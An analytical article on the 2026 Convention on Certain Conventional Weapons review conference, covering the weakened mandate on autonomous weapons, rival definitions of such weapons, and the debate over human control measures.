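Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, published a draft mandate on 23 October. It provided for negotiations on a new protocol, with a complete draft by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Schialer and Julien Thöni of Switzerland, the conference's president, began closed consultations with delegations five days later. On 29 October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations.

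Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster, and asked for a draft protocol within a year and 25 days of meetings to write it. They argued that delegates should deal with the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions beforehand. In a working paper dated 4 November, the United States proposed taking five years to produce a non-binding document. The conference's decision combined parts of these proposals, as the comparison by 日本時事新聞 shows.

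| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (WP.2) | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report to the Eighth Review Conference in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others (WP.7) | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference proposal (Schialer) | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
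| Decision adopted | Instrument, "without prejudging its nature" | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

### A conference without an agenda

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November with a renewed dispute over observers, and Russia blocked the agenda. Australia's *Working paper* (2025), on behalf of 49 other states, had protested against attempts to restrict observers in November 2025, but the parties' meeting that month lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and left no time to discuss the matter.

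The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. They also failed to agree on the opening part of their final declaration. The final document records these failures without naming the states responsible.

Delegates then discussed the mandate behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Løvold, who writes the newsletter *Spoiler Alert*, plainly favours a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said in the corridors. But it gives specific wording for each stage, and the last version matches the decision the parties published.

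- **Early in the week:** A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted the one-year deadline.
- **Thursday evening:** Square brackets, which mark disputed words, surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". The text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
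- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the Convention is itself a framework with protocols attached.
- **Friday night:** The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but carry "the presumption of a protocol". After that the presumption disappeared too.
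- **About 2:00 on Saturday:** The text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- **By 3:30:** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. If so, redefining what the talks would produce could not have won Russia's agreement, and supporters had given up the word "protocol" without getting "negotiate" in return. They may have realised this too late. They may also have judged that a weak mandate was better than none, because the group would have had no authority to continue once the old one ran out.

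### What the expert group must do by 2028

The conference endorsed the elements from September and told the group to use them as the basis for an instrument. In the final document, to be published as CCW/CONF.VII/11, the conference asked the group to specify the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. To do so, the group is to examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs to be codified and developed.

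Its report must also include recommendations on the instrument's legal nature and form, a question the parties avoided. These must cover whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol.

The group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions are on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and together will cost an estimated $348,700. The chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group will submit its report to their 2028 meeting. The small office that supports the Convention will get one more full-time employee to handle the extra work.

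This comes to 20 days over two years, compared with the 30 the group needed to agree on the elements. Schialer's proposal would have provided 30 days, and the seven states' proposal 25 in a single year. Delegates start with an agreed text this time, but they also have to settle disputes they previously left open and write whatever clauses the chosen form requires. In den Bosch has described himself as the outgoing chair, so someone else will have to lead the talks.

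### Progress or an empty agreement

Many of those who wanted a treaty were scathing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal. A diplomat told Farge that the military powers had imposed many obstacles. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), published on the law professor Andreas Ziegler's blog, stresses the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

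Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they had sought is only partly true. The United States had asked the parties to decide now that the instrument would be non-binding and to allow until 2029 for a first version, but they agreed to neither. Russia had wanted a forum for discussions, but the group must produce a document by a fixed date. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the parties have moved forward from the 2023 mandate, which required only elements.

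The two governments did keep their veto, and on this point the critics have the better argument. The group must adopt its report by consensus, including the recommendation on legal form. Supporters of binding rules can block a recommendation for a non-binding text, just as Russia can block one for a protocol, but a deadlock leaves the law as it is, which suits governments that want no new rules.

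The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the attention it received suggests, since the same diplomats will meet and argue over wording either way. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious. With those words in the mandate, a delegation that wanted an instrument without any bans would have had to explain how it fulfilled the group's task. Now a delegation that proposes a ban, for example on autonomous weapons that target people, must first show that the law needs developing.

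Supporters still have a reason to take part. In November 2026 they had a list of provisions but no complete instrument to show governments. If the group finishes a text by 2028 but cannot agree on its form, supporters can take a draft that opponents helped write and propose it as a treaty elsewhere.

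## Defining the weapon

The instrument's drafters will start from paragraph 25 of the September report, which describes the weapons. As EJIL: Talk! quotes it, the paragraph covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening, in a way that "results in loss of life".

Delegates call this a working characterisation, which commits them to less than a definition would. Like a definition, though, it determines which weapons the other provisions cover. If it left out loitering munitions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would miss some of the weapons most likely to do so. If it included every heat-seeking missile, armies would refuse strict limits on the whole category.

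### Rival definitions

The ICRC and the Pentagon disagree about a treaty but define autonomous weapons in almost the same way. Sari (2026) quotes both definitions in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC defines them as weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention.

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States explained that this includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

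In 2011 the British defence ministry used a much stricter definition. An autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher level intent and direction", and its individual actions might not be predictable, according to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*. No weapon could do that at the time. The test is less far-fetched now that software that follows broad instructions in ordinary language is common, but it is still the wrong test, because a munition can mistake a harvester for a tank without understanding its commander's intentions.

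In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, China listed five features that a weapon must have to meet its definition: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban built on this definition would require its signatories to give up almost nothing. In 2022 China reused the list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and put those that stay under human control in a separate, acceptable category. The features make more sense as a description of what to ban than as a test of which weapons the instrument covers.

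### Capability or purpose

A treaty can define a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers built it for. The Convention's older protocols mostly define weapons by purpose, with awkward results. Protocol III defines an incendiary weapon as one "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Armies can therefore argue that the definition excludes white phosphorus shells, which cause terrible burns, because their purpose is to make smoke. The amended mines protocol uses the same phrase for anti-personnel mines, but the states that banned those mines in 1997 dropped "primarily" from their definition.

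A purpose test would be even easier to escape here. A manufacturer could sell a munition as a reconnaissance drone that can also strike, or add the ability to choose targets in a software update years after the sale. Small changes in wording can reintroduce the test. The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, which WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2026) reprints for student delegates, gives the ICRC's definition as covering weapons "designed to" select and engage targets. The more recent ICRC wording that Sari quotes omits those words.

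Under paragraph 25, whether a system meets the definition does not depend on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, In den Bosch, put on record on 4 September 2026 the understanding that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. The group had considered proposals to define the weapon by purpose or primary function and had not adopted them.

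This closes the loophole but broadens the category. A ship's gun that can fire by itself remains an autonomous weapon while its crew operates it by hand, because it still has the capability. A rule that limited how long autonomous weapons may operate would then also limit a gun with a sailor at the controls, which nobody intends. Drafters can avoid this by keeping capability in the definition and limiting the rules on use to times when the weapon selects targets for itself.

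### "Lethal" or any force

The word "lethal" has been in the Convention's mandates since 2013, but governments have never agreed on what it adds. Some consider it an important reference to a system's ability to use lethal force, according to the Secretary-General's report in WFUNA's guide. Others reply that lethality depends on how people use a weapon, that the word has no basis in humanitarian law, and that non-lethal force can also break the law. Using an autonomous weapon to wreck a village's water pumps, for example, is an attack on civilian objects even if no one is killed.

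The Pentagon's directive avoids the problem because its scope clause covers "lethal or non-lethal" force, according to the text Scharre (2023) annotated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The wording changed between drafts in Geneva. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 kept "lethal" in the name but added that a weapon still falls in the category even if someone can use it merely to injure people or damage objects. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had removed text defining "lethal". The main sentence of the chair's June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, did not mention loss of life, but the final version does.

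A weapon can meet the "results in loss of life" test before it has killed anyone because, under the chair's statement, "is capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement. Without that statement, the phrase could be read to require an actual death. A munition that can kill therefore qualifies even if its user sends it against an empty radar station, while a device that can only fire a net at small drones does not. Autonomous weapons that fire rubber bullets or tear gas are harder to classify, because their makers will say that they do not kill. A drafter who wanted to cover them could replace the phrase with "apply force" without excluding anything the capability test now includes.

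### Which tasks count

Much of what a modern weapon does by itself matters little for a treaty. Taking off, avoiding trees and flying home without help does not make a drone an autonomous weapon under any of the five definitions, except perhaps the British one. Most definitions concentrate on selecting and attacking targets, which the ICRC calls the "critical functions". Turkey listed self-protection alongside navigation among the functions that the September report should allow. But self-protection does not belong with navigation, because a vehicle that returns fire by itself has selected a target.

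The Secretary-General's report also records a disagreement over whether the definition should require artificial intelligence. This requirement would exclude older systems that follow fixed rules, although their errors are no less dangerous to people nearby.

Once drafters have chosen the tasks, they have to join them with "and" or "or". A bill in the US Congress covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further intervention. Under that wording, a missile that steers itself towards an aircraft picked out by the pilot who fired it might count, because it engages the target alone. With "and", as in paragraph 25, a weapon falls outside the definition if a person performs just one of the three tasks, which creates an incentive to give people a token role. Several governments told the Secretary-General that nominal human input, which does not materially affect how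 the weapon selects or engages targets, should not be enough to exclude a weapon.

The verb "identify" raises a similar worry. Acheson notes that the chair restored it to the draft despite fears that it would narrow the characterisation. A manufacturer could claim that its munition only reacts to heat and does not identify anything, or that the officer had already identified the target by choosing "tanks" from a menu.

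Sari thinks that delegates have put too much weight on these connecting words. In NATO doctrine, people and machines select a target by narrowing down a pool of candidates until something is left to attack. For example, headquarters may give priority to tanks, an officer may choose the valley, and the munition may choose one vehicle. All three take part in selection, so the question of whether the machine "selects" has no clear answer. It is more useful to ask how people and the machine divided the work, and above all who or what picked the object that the weapon hit.

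### What the operator sets in advance

Armies always give a munition some instructions before launching it, so if any setting entered by a person counted as human intervention, the category would be empty. The December draft dealt with this in one sentence, which keeps a weapon in the category even if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Paragraph 25 is more complicated, and the chair spent much of his statement explaining it.

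The paragraph distinguishes between "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" and a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that a weapon still meets the characterisation if people have given it only a category or class of targets and it determines which members to attack. It falls outside only if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the target or group, and his example was a particular formation they had identified.

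The munition over the valley road is therefore an autonomous weapon. Its officer set it to attack tanks within ten square kilometres, and "tanks in this area" is a class, however small the area. If the officer had instead watched five tanks park in an orchard and launched five munitions that could strike only those vehicles, a person would have determined the group, and the munitions would not be autonomous weapons.

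Without the chair's explanation, a government could stretch "specific group" to include every enemy vehicle in a province. The phrase resembles the Pentagon's description of semi-autonomous weapons, so American officials will be familiar with the distinction, but they might not draw the line in the same place.

The characterisation depends on what a weapon can do, while the exception depends on what people did before a particular attack, so the same weapon could be classified differently from one attack to the next. A munition able to hunt any tank is an autonomous weapon under the capability test, but the exception might exclude it when it is used against the five tanks in the orchard. Drafters could resolve this by defining the weapon by its capability alone and moving the exception into the rules on use.

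Nobody objected after the chair read out his understanding. Only Turkey took the floor. It said it would not talk about paragraph 25, then called the characterisation "descriptive" and without prejudice to future understandings. If the same words end up in a treaty, governments may consult the negotiating record where the text is ambiguous, but the text comes first. The next draft should explicitly state the distinction between a class and a group, which is too important to leave in an automatic transcript.

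### Listing exclusions

Several governments want certain anti-aircraft and missile defences left out. As WFUNA's reprint of the Secretary-General's report shows, they argue that these systems are defensive, that their software follows deterministic rules rather than estimating probabilities, and that armies have used them for decades without legal controversy.

Defensive systems can make fatal mistakes. In 2003 the computer of an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as a missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew members. If deterministic software makes such a mistake, it will make it again whenever it receives the same inputs. Whether a weapon is defensive also depends on what the army is doing at the time, since the same launcher can protect an airfield or an advancing column.

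Drafters have good reason to treat defensive systems leniently, because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond and is by nature a military objective. But they can write that leniency into the treaty's rules and still include the systems in its definition. The Pentagon's directive classes supervised defensive weapons as autonomous, then exempts many of them from its special approval procedure. Excluding these weapons from the definition would remove every duty, including the duty to train the crew.

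The December draft mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and paragraph 25 still leaves room for future understandings. Governments will therefore probably bring their lists of systems to exclude to the 2027 sessions.

### Five systems under five definitions

Existing weapons are the best test of a definition because people know how they behave. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records an early discussion in which 14 individual experts and representatives of 20 states drew on experience with such weapons to consider where the limits on autonomy should lie. The table applies the five definitions to four weapons and one piece of software. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not official classifications.

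| System | Red Cross | US directive | British, 2011 | China, 2018 | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun with an automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Yes, in rudimentary form | No, mines are exempt | No | No | Unclear |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drone homing on a tank its operator chose | No | No, semi-autonomous | No | No | No, but unclear if it can switch targets |
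| Decision-support system | No | No | No | No | No, but unclear if linked to a weapon |

The Phalanx, an American ship-defence gun, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. According to Sari, it searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that at least 30 countries had human-supervised defensive systems of this general type. Phalanx does not meet the Chinese test because its crew can switch it off and it does not learn. It usually targets missiles, but it could also kill a pilot, which satisfies paragraph 25.

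*Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) counts mines among the autonomous weapons already in use. The WFUNA student guide disagrees, on the grounds that a mine responds passively and does not actively select anything. Paragraph 25 could support either reading. A pressure plate hardly "identifies" a tank, but some modern anti-vehicle mines use sound and ground vibrations to tell tanks from trucks, and it is hard to say why such a mine should be treated differently from a munition that does the same in the air. The amended mines protocol already restricts both kinds of mine. A new instrument should state whether it adds to those restrictions or leaves mines alone.

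**The radar-hunting munition.** Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar transmission, then dives at the source. It is the table's clearest case of an autonomous weapon because its users choose only a class of target (enemy radars) and the munition finds a particular radar to attack. It still fails the British test because it cannot understand its commander's intentions, and the Chinese test because it does not learn new behaviour.

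A homing drone follows a tank that an operator has marked on a screen, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person chose that tank, so the drone falls outside all five definitions. But if smoke hides the tank and the software locks on to a similar vehicle nearby, the drone has selected a target that nobody authorised. The test under paragraph 25 is whether the drone is able to do this, which depends on code that may change with the next update.

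The British and Chinese columns contain no "yes", which shows how a government can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns. The Red Cross and American columns differ only on mines, because of an explicit exemption rather than the basic wording. Like both of these definitions, paragraph 25 covers the gun and the munition, so countries that already use such weapons have accepted, at least for discussion, a description that includes them.

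Drafters will need more cases than these five. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of Lethal Autonomous* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, catalogues realistic situations in which armies could use autonomous weapons. Testing each new draft against a fixed set of such scenarios would show delegates which weapons a change of wording had added to the definition or removed from it.

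### Where decision support ends

Sari distinguishes decision-support systems, which inform decisions to use force, from autonomous weapons, which apply force.

SIPRI concluded that the rolling text would not cover software that suggests targets for a person to approve. Some participants in the debate think this software falls within the expert group's mandate because it raises similar legal and humanitarian concerns, and they cite Israel's reported use of AI to inform targeting decisions in Gaza. An officer who approves a hundred suggestions an hour may know no more about each target than an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

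That is a strong argument for regulating the software, but a weaker one for calling it an autonomous weapon. A definition that covered every program that informs an attack would also cover maps, intelligence databases and weather forecasts, and would give governments that dislike the talks a good reason to reject the whole text. It would be better to specify what human approval must involve, as part of the rule on human control.

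A network of machines is harder to define than a single weapon. Suppose one drone photographs a road, a computer fifty kilometres away marks a vehicle, and a second drone attacks it with no person in between. None of the three machines is an autonomous weapon by itself. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, and the US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) refers to an "onboard weapon system", wording that best fits a single machine. The phrase "operating together" in paragraph 25 covers the whole network, so an army cannot avoid the rules by dividing the tasks among several machines.

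In den Bosch told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase meant essentially the same as the old one and merely avoided words that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this in the EJIL: Talk! article. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they may well operate together. Because the capability to operate together is enough, sensors and computers that might feed an attack could count as parts of a weapon, and states might have to review their legality.

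Drafters could keep the advantage of a broad definition and avoid most of its excess by counting a component as part of an autonomous weapon only if its output can lead to an attack without a further human decision. A decision-support system would then fall outside the definition as long as an officer approves each strike. It would become part of an autonomous weapon if engineers connected it to a drone and removed the approval step.

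### Whether the definition must come first

Some governments have argued for years that states cannot negotiate rules for a weapon before defining it. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the definition among the main disagreements after the September 2025 session. Even on 3 September 2026, the day before the official date of adoption, the chair asked delegates not to touch paragraph 25 because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

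The objection is more than a delaying tactic, because a defence ministry cannot judge what it would lose under a ban until it knows which of its weapons the ban covers. The United States had long thought a working definition unnecessary, since humanitarian law applies to every weapon. By 2024 it had noticed that delegations were reaching different conclusions about what the talks should produce because they had different weapons in mind. Diplomats will want a ban if they imagine an unstoppable learning machine but will see no need for a treaty if they imagine a ship's gun.

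Other governments replied to the Secretary-General that states could agree on a definition while negotiating specific prohibitions, and did not need an exact one to begin. The ban on cluster munitions supports their view. In February 2007, governments meeting in Oslo committed to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", without settling which ones did. They finished the definition in May 2008 along with the rest of the treaty. The definition excludes weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Negotiators could hardly have chosen those conditions before they knew what the ban would require.

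Here too, the scope governments will accept depends on the rules that come with it. They can accept a broad definition if the prohibitions are narrow and the other duties are practical, but they will fight for a narrow one if the treaty bans everything it covers. Settling the definition first would require delegates to agree on the scope of obligations they have not seen.

The objection has also become much weaker since September 2026, because all the parties have accepted a working text. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the version in the July draft "workable and principled", and In den Bosch told the parties that the final version was meant "to withstand the test of time".

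However, their agreement may not hold in treaty negotiations. During the last week of talks, Portugal said delegates could be more flexible because they were not negotiating a treaty, and France also reminded colleagues that the text was not one. Some governments may have accepted a broad description because it did not bind them. If the group starts writing binding prohibitions in 2027, those governments will have reason to reopen paragraph 25, and a delegation that wants to keep it broad will probably have to offer something in return.

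### A shared technical vocabulary

Part of the disagreement is about ordinary words. The December draft refers to a "human operator" and paragraph 25 to a "human being operating the system", while the chair's statement adds those who plan or decide on an attack. These terms may all refer to one person or to several. It is unclear whether they include the engineer who programmed the target profile.

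The title of a 2025 Brazilian paper proposes an ontological standard from the IEEE, an international engineering association, as a "building block for confidence building measures" and for the development and use of autonomous weapons. The paper is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). A volume from FUNAG, a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry, includes earlier Brazilian proposals for working definitions.

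An ontology in this sense defines a set of terms and states how they relate, precisely enough for a computer to find contradictions. The IEEE standard, published in 2021, does this for robots and automated systems, with sections on ethical norms, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations.

For autonomous weapons, such a vocabulary could give separate names to a person's choice of a class of targets and a machine's choice of one object within that class, both of which delegates now call selection. It could also list the ways a person can intervene, such as approving, vetoing, redirecting or switching off, and state which must be possible at each stage. Two governments exchanging information about their weapon reviews would then know whether they had tested for the same thing. The vocabulary would also help translators, since the Convention's texts have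 to mean the same in several languages.

An ontology can describe exactly what a mine's fuse does, but it cannot settle political choices such as whether a treaty should cover mines. The IEEE also wrote its standard for robots in general, so military lawyers would have to add terms such as "attack" and "military objective" with their legal meanings intact. Governments are unlikely to let a private association alter their obligations by revising a standard. They could instead copy the terms they need into a technical annex, like the one in the amended mines protocol that sets specifications for detectability and self-destruction, and update it themselves when the technology changes.

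## Turning human control into a rule

Hardly any government in Geneva disputes that people should keep some control over autonomous weapons. Even Russia, which wants no new rules, said in September 2026 that human control is an important part of complying with humanitarian law, according to a United Nations transcript. A duty to approve each target would amount to a ban on autonomous weapons, so drafters who want to regulate them have to work out what else an officer can control and how much of that control the law should require.

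### From a phrase to a list of limits

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in an April 2013 paper on British policy, in which it called for such control "over individual attacks". The word "individual" matters because commanders already control campaigns as a whole. In its early papers the group wanted the people planning an attack to have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects, to start the attack by a positive action, and to be accountable for the outcome. A soldier who presses a button at every on-screen prompt would not be in meaningful control.

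Horowitz and Scharre tried to pin the idea down in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They started from existing weapons, since nobody steers an artillery shell after firing it and few people would call shells uncontrolled. Their test has three parts:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
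- Proper design, testing and training make their control effective.

The officer on the valley road could pass this test with an autonomous munition, but only after learning how it behaves in such terrain and checking who else uses the road.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set different conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under their tracking condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under their tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects. The munition over the valley fails the tracking condition because it senses only heat and outline. If a school bus pulled in behind the tank, the officer would have a reason to stop, but the munition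 would not respond to it.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon. A machine that reliably turned away from buses might meet both better than a cruder one monitored by a tired soldier. The conditions usefully correct the habit of equating control with supervision, but they are hard to use in a treaty because governments would have to agree on when software responds to reasons.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Boulanin and colleagues from SIPRI and the ICRC, gave drafters more help by sorting practical measures into three groups. Users can limit the weapon's targets, its time and area of operation, and its effects. They can control the environment by choosing places without civilians or keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They can also arrange the interaction between people and machine so that someone can supervise and step in. Stronger measures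 in one group can partly make up for weaker ones in another. For example, a munition that nobody can recall is less worrying over an empty, fenced range than over a suburb.

This approach replaces the question of how much control is meaningful with the question of which limits a particular attack needs. Most of the measures discussed in Geneva since then come from the first group. Keeping civilians out has largely disappeared from the talks, although the amended mines protocol already requires it for some mines.

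### Judgment, control and the order of the words

The Pentagon adopted its own formula in 2012, before the campaign began. Its Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can finish exercising judgment before launch, whereas "control" suggests continued involvement afterwards. American diplomats have defended this distinction ever since. In March 2026, they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

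Pakistan gave the best answer to that proposal in the debate on 1 September. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander could take every care and still launch a weapon that nobody could restrain.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". As Belgium noted, this was already a compromise, because many delegations had started from "meaningful human control". The ICRC still uses the older phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement from the week of the Review Conference. "Context-appropriate" reflects the fact that a ship's gun and a munition over a town need different kinds of control. Sri Lanka feared that armies would cite the context whenever they wanted to lower the standard of control, and wanted a core requirement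 that applied in all circumstances.

In the last week of talks the chair, In den Bosch, reversed the order to "control and human judgment", so "human" now applied only to "judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase, read as a single concept, might suggest continuous human control while the weapon operates. Pakistan objected that the new phrase might suggest a machine could control itself. This worry had some basis, because the United Kingdom's delegate described human mechanisms as "only one facet" of the controls that lawful use may require. Norway was sceptical of the reversal and said that the old wording was "already a major concession".

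The chair's draft added that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Some delegations found this sentence too strict and others found it too weak. Israel thought it required a human decision for each use, which in its view humanitarian law does not require. Norway thought it ended people's obligation too early, since a determination before activation might be enough even if circumstances then changed. Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly".

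Ireland proposed that people must also keep the "capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that a crew facing an incoming missile has seconds to act and could not intervene meaningfully. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can stop the attack.

Norway then offered wording that is worth reviving in 2027. People would have to retain the capacity to act on their judgments, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". The duty would then depend on the situation. The crew would have nothing to reassess in the few seconds before a missile hits a ship, because little changes in that time. But a great deal changes on a valley road in an hour, so the officer would need either a way to call off the munition or limits so tight that no likely change could make the attack unlawful.

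The delegations disagreed more over labels than over substance. The ICRC said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It noted that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point. Norway, Pakistan and Bulgaria accepted that control need not be constant and direct.

The final report kept the reversed order, but governments still described it in their own ways. A week after adoption, Italy welcomed the recognition of "human judgment and control", the order it had just given up, while the United States praised the report for explaining why "control and human judgment" are necessary, according to the United Nations transcript. The words alone settle very little, and more depends on the measures attached to them.

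### Paragraph 36, measure by measure

In the July 2026 draft, paragraph 36 contained both the general requirement and the measures for meeting it. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises four of these measures: a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, human authority over changes to the mission, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. During the final week the chair moved the general requirement into separate paragraphs, and by the afternoon of 4 September paragraph 36 contained only the measures.

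Delegations disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC argued that every autonomous weapon needs all the measures, though the details will vary. It said that the measures set no maximum area or time, and that armies already apply them to existing weapons. Canada, Australia and Israel saw the measures as tools that a state chooses from according to the circumstances. The chair's introductory sentence avoided taking either position, which Norway called "quite clever". A treaty cannot leave the point open, however, because a state that skipped a measure would not know whether it had broken the law.

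**Chain of command.** People must operate the weapon within a responsible chain of human command. The December draft paired this with a human assessment of legal obligations. On 3 September the chair split these into two measures. The United States disputed the wording of the second, but two days earlier it had proposed replacing it with something it described as always necessary, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, including expected civilian deaths and injuries. The officer in the valley would then have to estimate, before launch, who might be on the road, which is most of what the original measure would have achieved. China objected to the word "responsible" as subjective and wanted each state to interpret it for itself.

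The chain of command may also leave out some of the people who control the systems, and a technician who loads the target profile might be one of them. According to a UN transcript, the chair referred separately to personnel who control the systems in another part of the text for this reason.

**Limits on the operation.** The December draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements (attacks) the weapon can carry out by itself. The chair then removed the limit on engagements. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it but wanted the limit restored as concrete guidance, because making a weapon stop for renewed authorisation after a few attacks is a practical way to keep it within the commander's intentions. Nigeria and the ICRC agreed with Norway, while Denmark welcomed the removal. The list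 of adopted measures in 日本時事新聞 does not mention the number of attacks.

A government's position on the words "human control" is a poor guide to the limits it will accept. China, which insisted on the words, found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to keep only the limit on types of target. The United States, which had opposed them, thought the draft too weak where it required only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. Its delegate said that people need to limit those effects as far as the rules on attacks require.

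**Changes to mission parameters.** The December draft requires that a weapon be unable to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. Without such a rule, a munition sent to find tanks might learn that fuel trucks travel with them and start attacking trucks. Belgium noticed that the later wording would let any human authorise a change, even an employee of the manufacturer, and asked for the text to specify "a human operating the system". Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate humanitarian law, and the United States saw practical and legal problems with the measure.

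The measure limiting a system's changes to its mission parameters may have been dropped on the last night of the talks. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey still cited it as paragraph 36(d) and said for the record that it did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, France listed these limits among the elements missing from the report. If they are missing, this is the most damaging gap on the list, because the other limits an officer sets are worth little if the software can rewrite them.

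**Deactivation.** The December draft asked that people be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner, or that it be able to destroy or disable itself. The United States objected to "timely" because humanitarian law sets no general time limit on a weapon. It proposed instead a rule borrowed from the amended mines protocol, to neutralise the weapon, to the extent feasible, when it no longer serves its military purpose. It also suggested a separate measure, again where feasible, to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. Self-destruction cannot replace this second measure, because a munition set to destroy itself after an hour could still hit a bus that arrives after forty minutes. The adopted measure applies only "where feasible", so a cheap munition designed without a radio link could escape it.

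### What each limit changes

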